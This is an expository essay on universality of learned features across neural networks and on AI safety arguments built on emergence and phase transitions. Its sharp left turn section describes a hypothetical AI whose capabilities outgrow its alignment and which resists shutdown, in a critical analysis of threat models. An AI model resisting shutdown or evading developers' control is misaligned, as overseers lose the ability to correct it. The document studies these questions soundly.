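Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, apply the word "universal" to a network's parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, often a single neuron, that responds to a meaningful property of the input. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

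Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image networks with different designs. Each curve detector responds to curved edges at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background.

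They call this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing, for example if one responds to fur and the other to a dog's body. They write that a proper demonstration would establish what several features detect, find those same features in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

### Shared parts and shared exponents

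| | Universality class | Feature universality |
|---|---|---|
| What the members have in common | Critical exponents and scaling functions | Features and circuits |
| Where they differ | Constituents and short-range details | Random seed, architecture, training data, sometimes the task |
| Why they agree | Coarse-graining shrinks the irrelevant differences, leaving one fixed point | No agreed explanation |
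| What would refute it | A supposed member with different exponents | Unclear until someone says how many features must recur, and how closely |

In physics, universality means that systems with different parts share certain large-scale numbers, such as critical exponents. Feature universality is the claim that the parts themselves match across networks. Physicists do not expect this even of two samples of the same iron, which have the same magnetization at the same temperature although any particular spin may point up in one and down in the other. So even if two networks had the same critical exponents, we could not assume that a circuit found in one exists in the other.

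Interpretability researchers care whether circuits are universal because they want to apply what they learn from one network to the next. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" if the universality claim is true in its strongest form. If it is mostly false, they expect to have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

"Universal approximation" uses "universal" in a third, unrelated sense. A network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as we like. This theorem covers what networks can represent and doesn't predict what training will find. If anything, it leaves networks more room to differ. Gaussian universality and the universality classes of activation functions do not involve learned features either.

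### Matching neurons between networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an AlexNet-style network on the same photographs from different random starting weights. All four reached about 59% accuracy. Li and colleagues then matched each unit in the first network to the unit in the second whose activity correlated with it most. The share of units whose best match had a correlation of 0.5 or less was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

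Some units with no single match in the other network corresponded to a small group of units instead. When Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, they needed about five units on average in the first layer and two or three in the second. Two networks can therefore span the same small subspace of activity with different sets of units. In the deeper layers, they found that the predictions were poor even when the sum could include every unit, and they could not explain why.

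The units' average activity also had almost the same distribution in all four networks, although individual units varied widely. This resembles physics more than the matched units do, but a physicist would call it self-averaging, which means that large samples of one material have the same bulk properties. Universality requires different materials, and these networks had the same design and training data.

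In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison of GPT-2 language models trained from different random seeds. They classed only a small minority of neurons as universal.

### A task with a known list of features

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses a task whose possible features are known in advance from mathematics. The task is to combine two elements of a group, which is a set of operations that can be chained together, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings, a and b, and has to output the single reordering, ab, that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

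Each group has a short list of irreducible representations. A representation turns every operation into a matrix, in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches chaining the operations. The simplest useful one for five objects is the "sign", which is +1 for a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each possible answer c by

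trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹),

where ρ is the representation and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The correct answer always gets the highest score, though other answers can tie with it. With the sign alone, for example, 60 of the 120 reorderings tie. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in their grokking network.

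Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. In every case, a few representations accounted for at least 93% of the variance in the weights that read the inputs and write the answers. But the representations varied between runs. In 50 further runs on permutations of five objects, networks most often learned two representations, usually the sign representation and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Others learned more or different ones, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that weak universality holds, in that networks follow common principles, but they reject strong universality, which would require all similarly trained networks to have the same features and circuits.

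Even the weak version is disputed. Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same task under identical conditions and concluded that they use cosets instead of multiplying matrices. A coset here is a subset such as all the reorderings that move the first object to third place. The variance figures cannot settle the dispute because, apart from a constant, a record of which object lands in which place lies in the same space of functions as the standard representation. That space should therefore dominate the weights under both accounts.

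### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can solve even modular addition in different ways. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. One with ordinary attention added angles as Nanda and colleagues' network did, a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Another, whose attention was fixed at a constant value, used a method they call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and checks which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The scores for an answer c are:

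- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour circle, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it can't distinguish their sum, 10, from the first pair's sum, 8. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy with three was 100%. In tests on single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

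Both networks had the same task and data, so the difference in method came from attention. The Clock requires multiplying two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues write that networks go through sharp "algorithmic phase transitions" between the two methods as attention strength and width vary. Attention strength is a proper control parameter, and the dependence of the scores on a − b is a reasonable order parameter. But they used p = 59 throughout, so their experiments cannot show whether the change sharpens as the problem grows.

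McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number below 91. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the sets share.

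Any two networks that solve the same task agree at some level of description, even if it is only that both "add modulo n". A claim of universality at a higher level is therefore informative only if it rules something out. McCracken and colleagues make such a claim. They predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as the logarithm of n if it has trainable input vectors or more than one hidden layer, and they report very good logarithmic fits for Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learn all n/2 frequencies. Going from n = 100 to n = 10,000 doubles the number of frequencies if growth is logarithmic, but multiplies it by 100 if the network learns all n/2.

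Networks with different circuits share a growth law, and the theory predicts which design choices change that law. This seems closer to universality in physics than any matching of neurons between networks. However, there is still no critical point, and one task is little evidence for a universality class.

### When the measuring tool is unstable

Researchers often look for features in language models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each of the model's activity vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds, but otherwise identically, learned substantially different features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) puts the shared portion at about 30% for large dictionaries, counting two features as the same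 when the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.7. Its own retrained autoencoders shared 93% on average with a dictionary of only 15 features.

Whether a feature recurs under another seed seems to depend heavily on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The number of matched features still rose, from 470 to 17,856. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary.

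The autoencoders in each comparison were trained on the same network, so none of this shows that networks differ. But it does make networks harder to compare. If one autoencoder is trained on each of two language models and 30% of the features match, two autoencoders trained on a single model might have given the same figure, so the 30% is uninformative without that baseline.

The instability arises partly because a vector can have several sparse descriptions. In a plane, the vector (1, 1) is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical vector, but also a multiple of one diagonal vector. A dictionary containing the diagonal direction and one containing only the horizontal and vertical directions can both reconstruct it perfectly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports this explanation. Across 96 seeds, individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the low-dimensional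 subspaces they spanned did reappear, much as Li and colleagues had found for neurons.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes to build this freedom into the definition, so that two networks would have the same features if some rotation of one network's activity space lined up its features with the other's. The definition is sensible, but it makes a match easier to get. In a space of 512 dimensions, we can rotate any set of 512 perpendicular directions onto any other such set, regardless of what the directions represent. A convincing test would fit the rotation on some features and check it on others.

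At a coarser level, networks trained from different seeds look more alike. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the parts of four small language models respond to different patterns in text, and describes "an astonishing degree of universality" in the overall layout. That judgement rests largely on comparing the maps by eye.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It states that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models differ in architecture and training data, or one handles images and the other text. Like a claim in physics, and unlike Olah and colleagues' claim, it predicts what should happen as a quantity grows.

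"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested whether vision and language models represent data in similar ways, using 1,024 images with captions. It gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then found each item's 10 nearest neighbours in each model's representation. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would score about 1%, since each list holds 10 of 1,023 possible neighbours. The score was higher when the language model performed better.

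This measure tests less than the hypothesis claims. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' idealized theory implies that models agree on the distances between items, but the score depends only on which items are near each other. Three items at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same order of neighbours as three at 0, 1 and 100. Huh and colleagues saw only "a very weak trend" (quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026) when they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities.

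Later work has narrowed the claim further. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes a study by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to estimate the score each pair of models would get by chance. After the correction, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures but remained for nearest neighbours. Larger models seem to become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items.

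*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million items and found that the link between alignment and language performance weakened. The nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier may be dogs of any breed when there are 1,024 items, but are probably other terriers when there are a million, so alignment requires the models' representations to match on much finer distinctions. The original trend may therefore have reflected similarity in broad categories.

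*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the Platonic hypothesis as a strong form of universality and calls the evidence from similarity measures fragile. That criticism seems fair for the hypothesis as stated. The result about neighbours that survives is still interesting, because most of these models were not trained to agree with each other.

### What could play the part of the renormalization group?

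The renormalization group explains why different magnets have the same critical exponents, and it gives the rate at which each detail grows or fades. Three popular explanations for convergence between networks can be judged by whether they do the same.

Shared data is the most obvious explanation. Nearly all photographs contain edges and curves, so we would expect networks trained on them to develop detectors for both. This explains why Olah and colleagues found the same features in networks trained on photographs of scenes as in networks trained on photographs of objects. It also predicts that architecture and seed will not matter if the data stay the same. But the seed mattered in the group experiments, and the architecture mattered in the Clock and Pizza results.

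Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the data and the model's form determine its internal representation, apart from some listed freedom such as a change of coordinates. A simple case applies to language models. Suppose a model turns a context x into a vector f(x) with d components, and scores each token y by the product f(x)·g(y), where g(y) is the token's own vector. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of tokens y and y₀ is then f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If a second model with d components assigns the same probabilities in every context, all these ratios agree. We can take d tokens whose differences from y₀ point in independent directions and stack the differences into a matrix G, with G′ for the second model. Then

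G f(x) = G′ f′(x), so f(x) = G⁻¹G′ f′(x).

When two models' probabilities agree, their final representations are the same up to one fixed linear map. In this case, it can be proved that seed, optimizer and architecture are irrelevant to the final vector, apart from that map.

However, this conclusion covers only the last layer, not the circuits that lead to it. Real models never agree exactly, and if the token differences are all small in some direction, G⁻¹ magnifies small disagreements. A linear map can also change which points are close to each other. For example, (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2) is, but stretching the first axis threefold moves it to (3, 0), which is farther away. The argument therefore does not predict the agreement on neighbours that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction.

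The corresponding theorems for sparse autoencoders apply only when the dictionary directions are nearly perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this unlikely in large language models, which is consistent with the instability across seeds.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to reach simple solutions among the many that fit. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes a result for deep linear networks in which most of the best solutions are not aligned with each other, but those that gradient descent with finite steps tends to reach are aligned up to a rotation. In that case, convergence comes from the training method, and the starting weights are an irrelevant detail. This is the clearest example of a mechanism that makes some details irrelevant, as the renormalization group does, though it applies only to linear networks.

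Elsewhere, it is hard to define "simple" before seeing the results. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn low-dimensional representations, but they often learned higher-dimensional ones. The networks also tended to learn the standard representation over another four-dimensional one that performs better for the same total size of weights. The local learning coefficient λ from singular learning theory would be a better candidate measure of simplicity, because its definition does not depend on which solutions the networks learn. Estimating λ for networks that learned each solution would show whether the more common solution has the lower value.

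None of the three explanations gives the rate at which a detail's effect fades with width, but experimenters could measure it. They could train pairs of networks that differ in one respect, such as the seed or the strength of attention, at a range of widths, and record what share of the features or subspaces in each network has no counterpart in the other. If this share halved each time the width quadrupled, the detail would be irrelevant with an exponent of −1/2. If the share levelled off above zero, the difference would persist in networks of any size.

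## AI safety arguments that rest on emergence and phase transitions

Debates about AI safety also draw on emergence and phase transitions, as reasons to fear sudden danger or to hope for early warning. Four arguments are common:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Danger without warning | Larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Nobody can reliably foresee which. Some may be dangerous. | Tests on smaller models do not show that a larger one is safe. |
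| Sharp left turn | An AI's capabilities will at some point extend far beyond its training. Its alignment (its pursuit of the goals its developers intended) will not extend with them. | Developers will lose control of an AI that had seemed safe. |
| Developmental interpretability | Networks acquire their internal structure in distinct transitions. Researchers can detect each one and study what forms in it. | Researchers can catch dangerous structure while it is forming. |
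| Mirage | Sudden abilities are artifacts of the metric. The underlying improvement is smooth and therefore predictable. | Dangerous abilities will not take us by surprise. |

A change can be fast, unpredictable or a true phase transition, and each of these is possible without the others. Boiling is a true phase transition, but we can predict when water will boil. Bacteria can fill a flask within hours without any phase transition.

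### Danger without warning

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, argues that harmful abilities might appear abruptly as models grow. A model's average loss falls predictably with size, which encourages companies to build larger models. But performance on a single task can change abruptly, much as daily weather varies more than a seasonal average. For example, when one family of Google models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold growth. The paper's examples of abrupt scaling are all harmless.

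Wei and colleagues describe a case in which results from smaller models poorly predicted what a larger one could do. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that design.

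This argument requires abilities to be unpredictable, but it doesn't require a transition. Developers could prepare for a sharp jump if they knew when it was coming, and they could miss a gradual improvement if nobody measured it. They can even miss an ability that a finished model already has. For example, after a company fine-tuned GPT-3 for a fantasy game called AI Dungeon, players found that they could get it to discuss any topic. CSET adds that techniques invented after training, such as asking a model to think step by step, can greatly improve its performance. Neither the players' prompts nor these techniques changed the model's weights, so developers could not have predicted the results from a plot of ability against size.

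In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) defines emergence as a qualitative change caused by an increase in scale, and reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes. He argues that extrapolating trends is self-defeating, because one trend is that other trends break increasingly often. His evidence is four shifts: cheap storage made machine learning practical around 1995, computing power did the same for deep networks around 2015, language models began in 2020 to learn tasks from a few examples, and researchers discovered grokking in 2021.

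Steinhardt admits that selection and recency probably bias this list, though he offers to bet on more such shifts. The list also includes both changes in how researchers work and changes inside a single network. He calls all four items phase transitions, but machine learning took over gradually during the 1980s and 1990s, so that change was not sharp by his own definition. Forecasting contests he ran give mixed evidence. According to CSET, forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests in 2022, but their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate.

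### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this led humans to enjoy food and sex. When humans became intelligent enough to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to avoid it. Soares expects an AI to take a similar "sharp left turn", in which its skills start to work in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, while the restraints its developers trained into it fail.

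His explanation is that an AI learns the same general lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so training pushes it towards general competence. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers want. An AI with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Developers might therefore train an AI to accept shutdown in dozens of video games and find that it resists shutdown once it is more capable.

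The essential premise of Soares's "sharp left turn" argument is that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Despite its name, the argument does not need a phase transition. Soares says he does not mean recursive self-improvement either, only intelligence "general enough to be dangerous". The speed of the change matters because it determines whether developers see small failures first and have time to correct them. Predicting when the change will happen would give them more time but would not tell them how to keep the AI aligned.

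*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, summarizes an objection by Quintin Pope, who argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more of what they learned. Language models already learn from accumulated human knowledge, so he sees no reason to expect a second such leap. The review replies that progress also requires people to pick out the good ideas and build on them. An AI that could do all of this by itself might go far beyond existing knowledge, as mathematicians can without new data. Beren Millidge rejects the central premise and argues that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities.

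Human evolution is only one case, and Soares calls it the one real example we have. It is also hard to say what evidence would refute his view. He does not count a model's good answers to moral questions against it, because he expects models to give such answers before the turn. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he names none in advance and hopes to recognize them when he sees them.

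Experimenters could test Soares's premise by measuring both skill and obedience to instructions on unfamiliar tasks, across a series of increasingly capable models. If the gap between the two widened from model to model, that would support the premise, even if both curves were smooth. Emergent misalignment is only partial evidence, because it involves bad behaviour spreading to new topics without any leap in capability.

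### Catching structure as it forms

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues launched developmental interpretability as a research programme in 2023. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares studying finished models to an autopsy and argues that studying training would let developers intervene before unsafe behaviour forms. Intervening this way requires changes during training that are distinct enough to detect and separate, but the changes do not have to sharpen as networks grow. Singular learning theory, which inspired much of this work, does describe true phase transitions, but they occur as a Bayesian learner receives more data.

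Later work supports part of the argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that estimates of the local learning coefficient change at the same points in training as known events, such as the formation of particular attention heads. It calls this evidence "largely retrospective", because researchers match the changes to events they already know about. Nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

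The survey also describes better evidence that internal changes can give early warning. In a model trained to fill in missing words, attention heads that track syntax formed before the model's scores on a grammar test improved. When researchers suppressed this syntax tracking, the improvement came later. In another experiment, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was still flat.

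It is less clear that researchers can study transitions one at a time. Several types of attention head can form in the same short stretch of training. The survey also cites experiments in which a sudden change in the model's behaviour came from the combined effect of many heads, each of which gradually became an induction head.

Gradual internal change would help anyone monitoring a model, because a change that was abrupt at every level would give no warning. In Nanda and colleagues' grokking network, the circuit grew for a long time before test accuracy jumped, so someone who knew what to measure could have detected the change well before the jump. Developers can also intervene in training without detecting any transition. The survey describes models with 6.9 billion parameters that did not acquire certain knowledge about biological hazards because researchers had filtered it out of the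 training text.

Kendiukhov suggests that emergent abilities are phase transitions during training, because they depend on the pretraining loss. But when Du and colleagues plotted scores against that loss, they rose no more steeply in larger models, which suggests a crossover rather than a phase transition.

### Does a mirage remove the worry?

Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses the work of Schaeffer and colleagues to reach the opposite conclusion. It says we can perhaps put "to bed" the concern that a larger model might unexpectedly turn out to be malevolent. Schaeffer adds that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The article also says people sometimes call jumps in test scores "sharp left turns". This leaves out half of Soares's idea,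 because smooth scores do not show whether alignment is keeping up with capabilities.

The mirage argument depends on dangerous abilities being predictable, and a smooth loss does not make them so. To predict a dangerous ability, someone must find a smooth measure of that ability, track it in smaller models and know what level is dangerous. The average loss is almost useless for this. If a skill affects one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by only 0.000005.

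CSET gives an example of how hard it is to find a suitable measure. In an experiment by the RAND Corporation, groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours on plans for biological attacks, some with access to a language model and some without. The models of the time did not seem to help. But it is not obvious what smooth measure could be used to predict the size at which a future model would help. The trials also took almost a year to prepare and run after GPT-4's release.

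Smooth improvement can also be fast enough to be dangerous. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 1.2% to 12% and then 36%. Even at 80% reliability, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that counts completed attacks would score a model with 80% reliability near zero, so a smooth measure of single steps gives an earlier reason to worry.

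Researchers can estimate such rare events to some extent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Jones and colleagues (2025) took a small sample of queries and measured how likely each was to produce harmful behaviour. They could use the highest of these probabilities to extrapolate the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Both the warning argument and the mirage argument depend on how well researchers can predict abilities that current models lack. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this and found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, and so in a weaker model. With more fine-tuning examples, the ability appears in even weaker models.

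They describe the score on a task as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, A sets how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which the rise starts. With D fine-tuning examples, they assume that

E = k(log D)^α + C,

and fit the constants to many fine-tuned models. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

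Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then left out the later versions to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Task | How much more computation the first model with the ability needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
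| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Forecasting abilities up to a fourfold increase in computation is progress, because the models used for the forecasts performed at or near chance. But if a developer's next model uses ten times the computation of the current one, the forecast gives no warning of abilities that first appear between four and ten times. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with the thousandfold range that OpenAI had reported for abilities that smaller models already show.

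An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming test. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats lower, which they estimated would require about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in model size. Nobody could check the forecast because no LLaMA 2 model that large existed.

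The method also requires training examples of the ability being forecast, so developers could not use it to forecast an ability that nobody had thought of. For a dangerous ability, they would have to collect such examples and teach the ability to small models.

The forecasts do not require a phase transition. At any given loss, fine-tuning had the same effect in all three model sizes, so there is no sign that the change becomes sharper in larger models. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability that was already there.

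*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) compares many existing model families without fine-tuning them, using a few summary measures of their capabilities. With so many models, several abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves. The paper also reports accurate predictions of GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, based on models weaker than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's results were already available, so these predictions are a weaker test than a forecast published in advance.

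*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that forecasts made in advance are still underdeveloped for the abilities that matter most to safety.

### A steep rise in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported a score of 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects different models to the test on equal terms. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year (Epoch AI, September 2026). At that rate, it would have risen by only six or seven points between the two ARC results.

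The contrast shows that progress can be steady on average while scores on one test rise very steeply. No one could have predicted from the trend in Epoch's index alone when ARC-AGI-3 scores would rise sharply. Developers who had planned their safety tests around the March score would have had less than half a year to revise them.

The rise in scores does not show a phase transition. The two scores come from different models, whose developers may have changed the data, training methods and size together, so there is no single control parameter. The rise may also have been gradual. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported an intermediate score of 30.16%. Dividing each score by its distance from 100% gives 0.005 in March, 0.43 in late July and 1.7 in early September. This ratio grew roughly threefold a month in both periods, as it would on a smooth S-shaped curve. Three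 points are too few to establish such a curve, but they give no reason to prefer a jump.

The score also depends on the harness. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, with the same weights but a different harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme example, because a test on which every model starts near zero has the most room for a dramatic rise. We cannot infer from the two scores how often other abilities rise this fast, or whether a forecaster with better data could have predicted this rise.

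### How policy documents use the terms

The emergence debate reached policymakers in a simplified form. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in the race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", as Stanford HAI reports. The science committee of the US House of Representatives later wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" Wei and colleagues' paper, a much stronger claim than Schaeffer and colleagues made.

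CSET's explainer is more careful. It points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in the older sense, because developers design only the architecture and the training method. A regulator cannot use that sense of the word to decide which abilities to watch. CSET therefore concentrates on whether anyone can predict an ability, and notes that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps.

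The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly attributes the term "emergent" to "some researchers" and says such abilities may be hard to predict. It leaves open whether, and how far in advance, anyone will be able to predict what new models can do. A regulator can act on that uncertainty without deciding whether the abilities arise through a phase transition.
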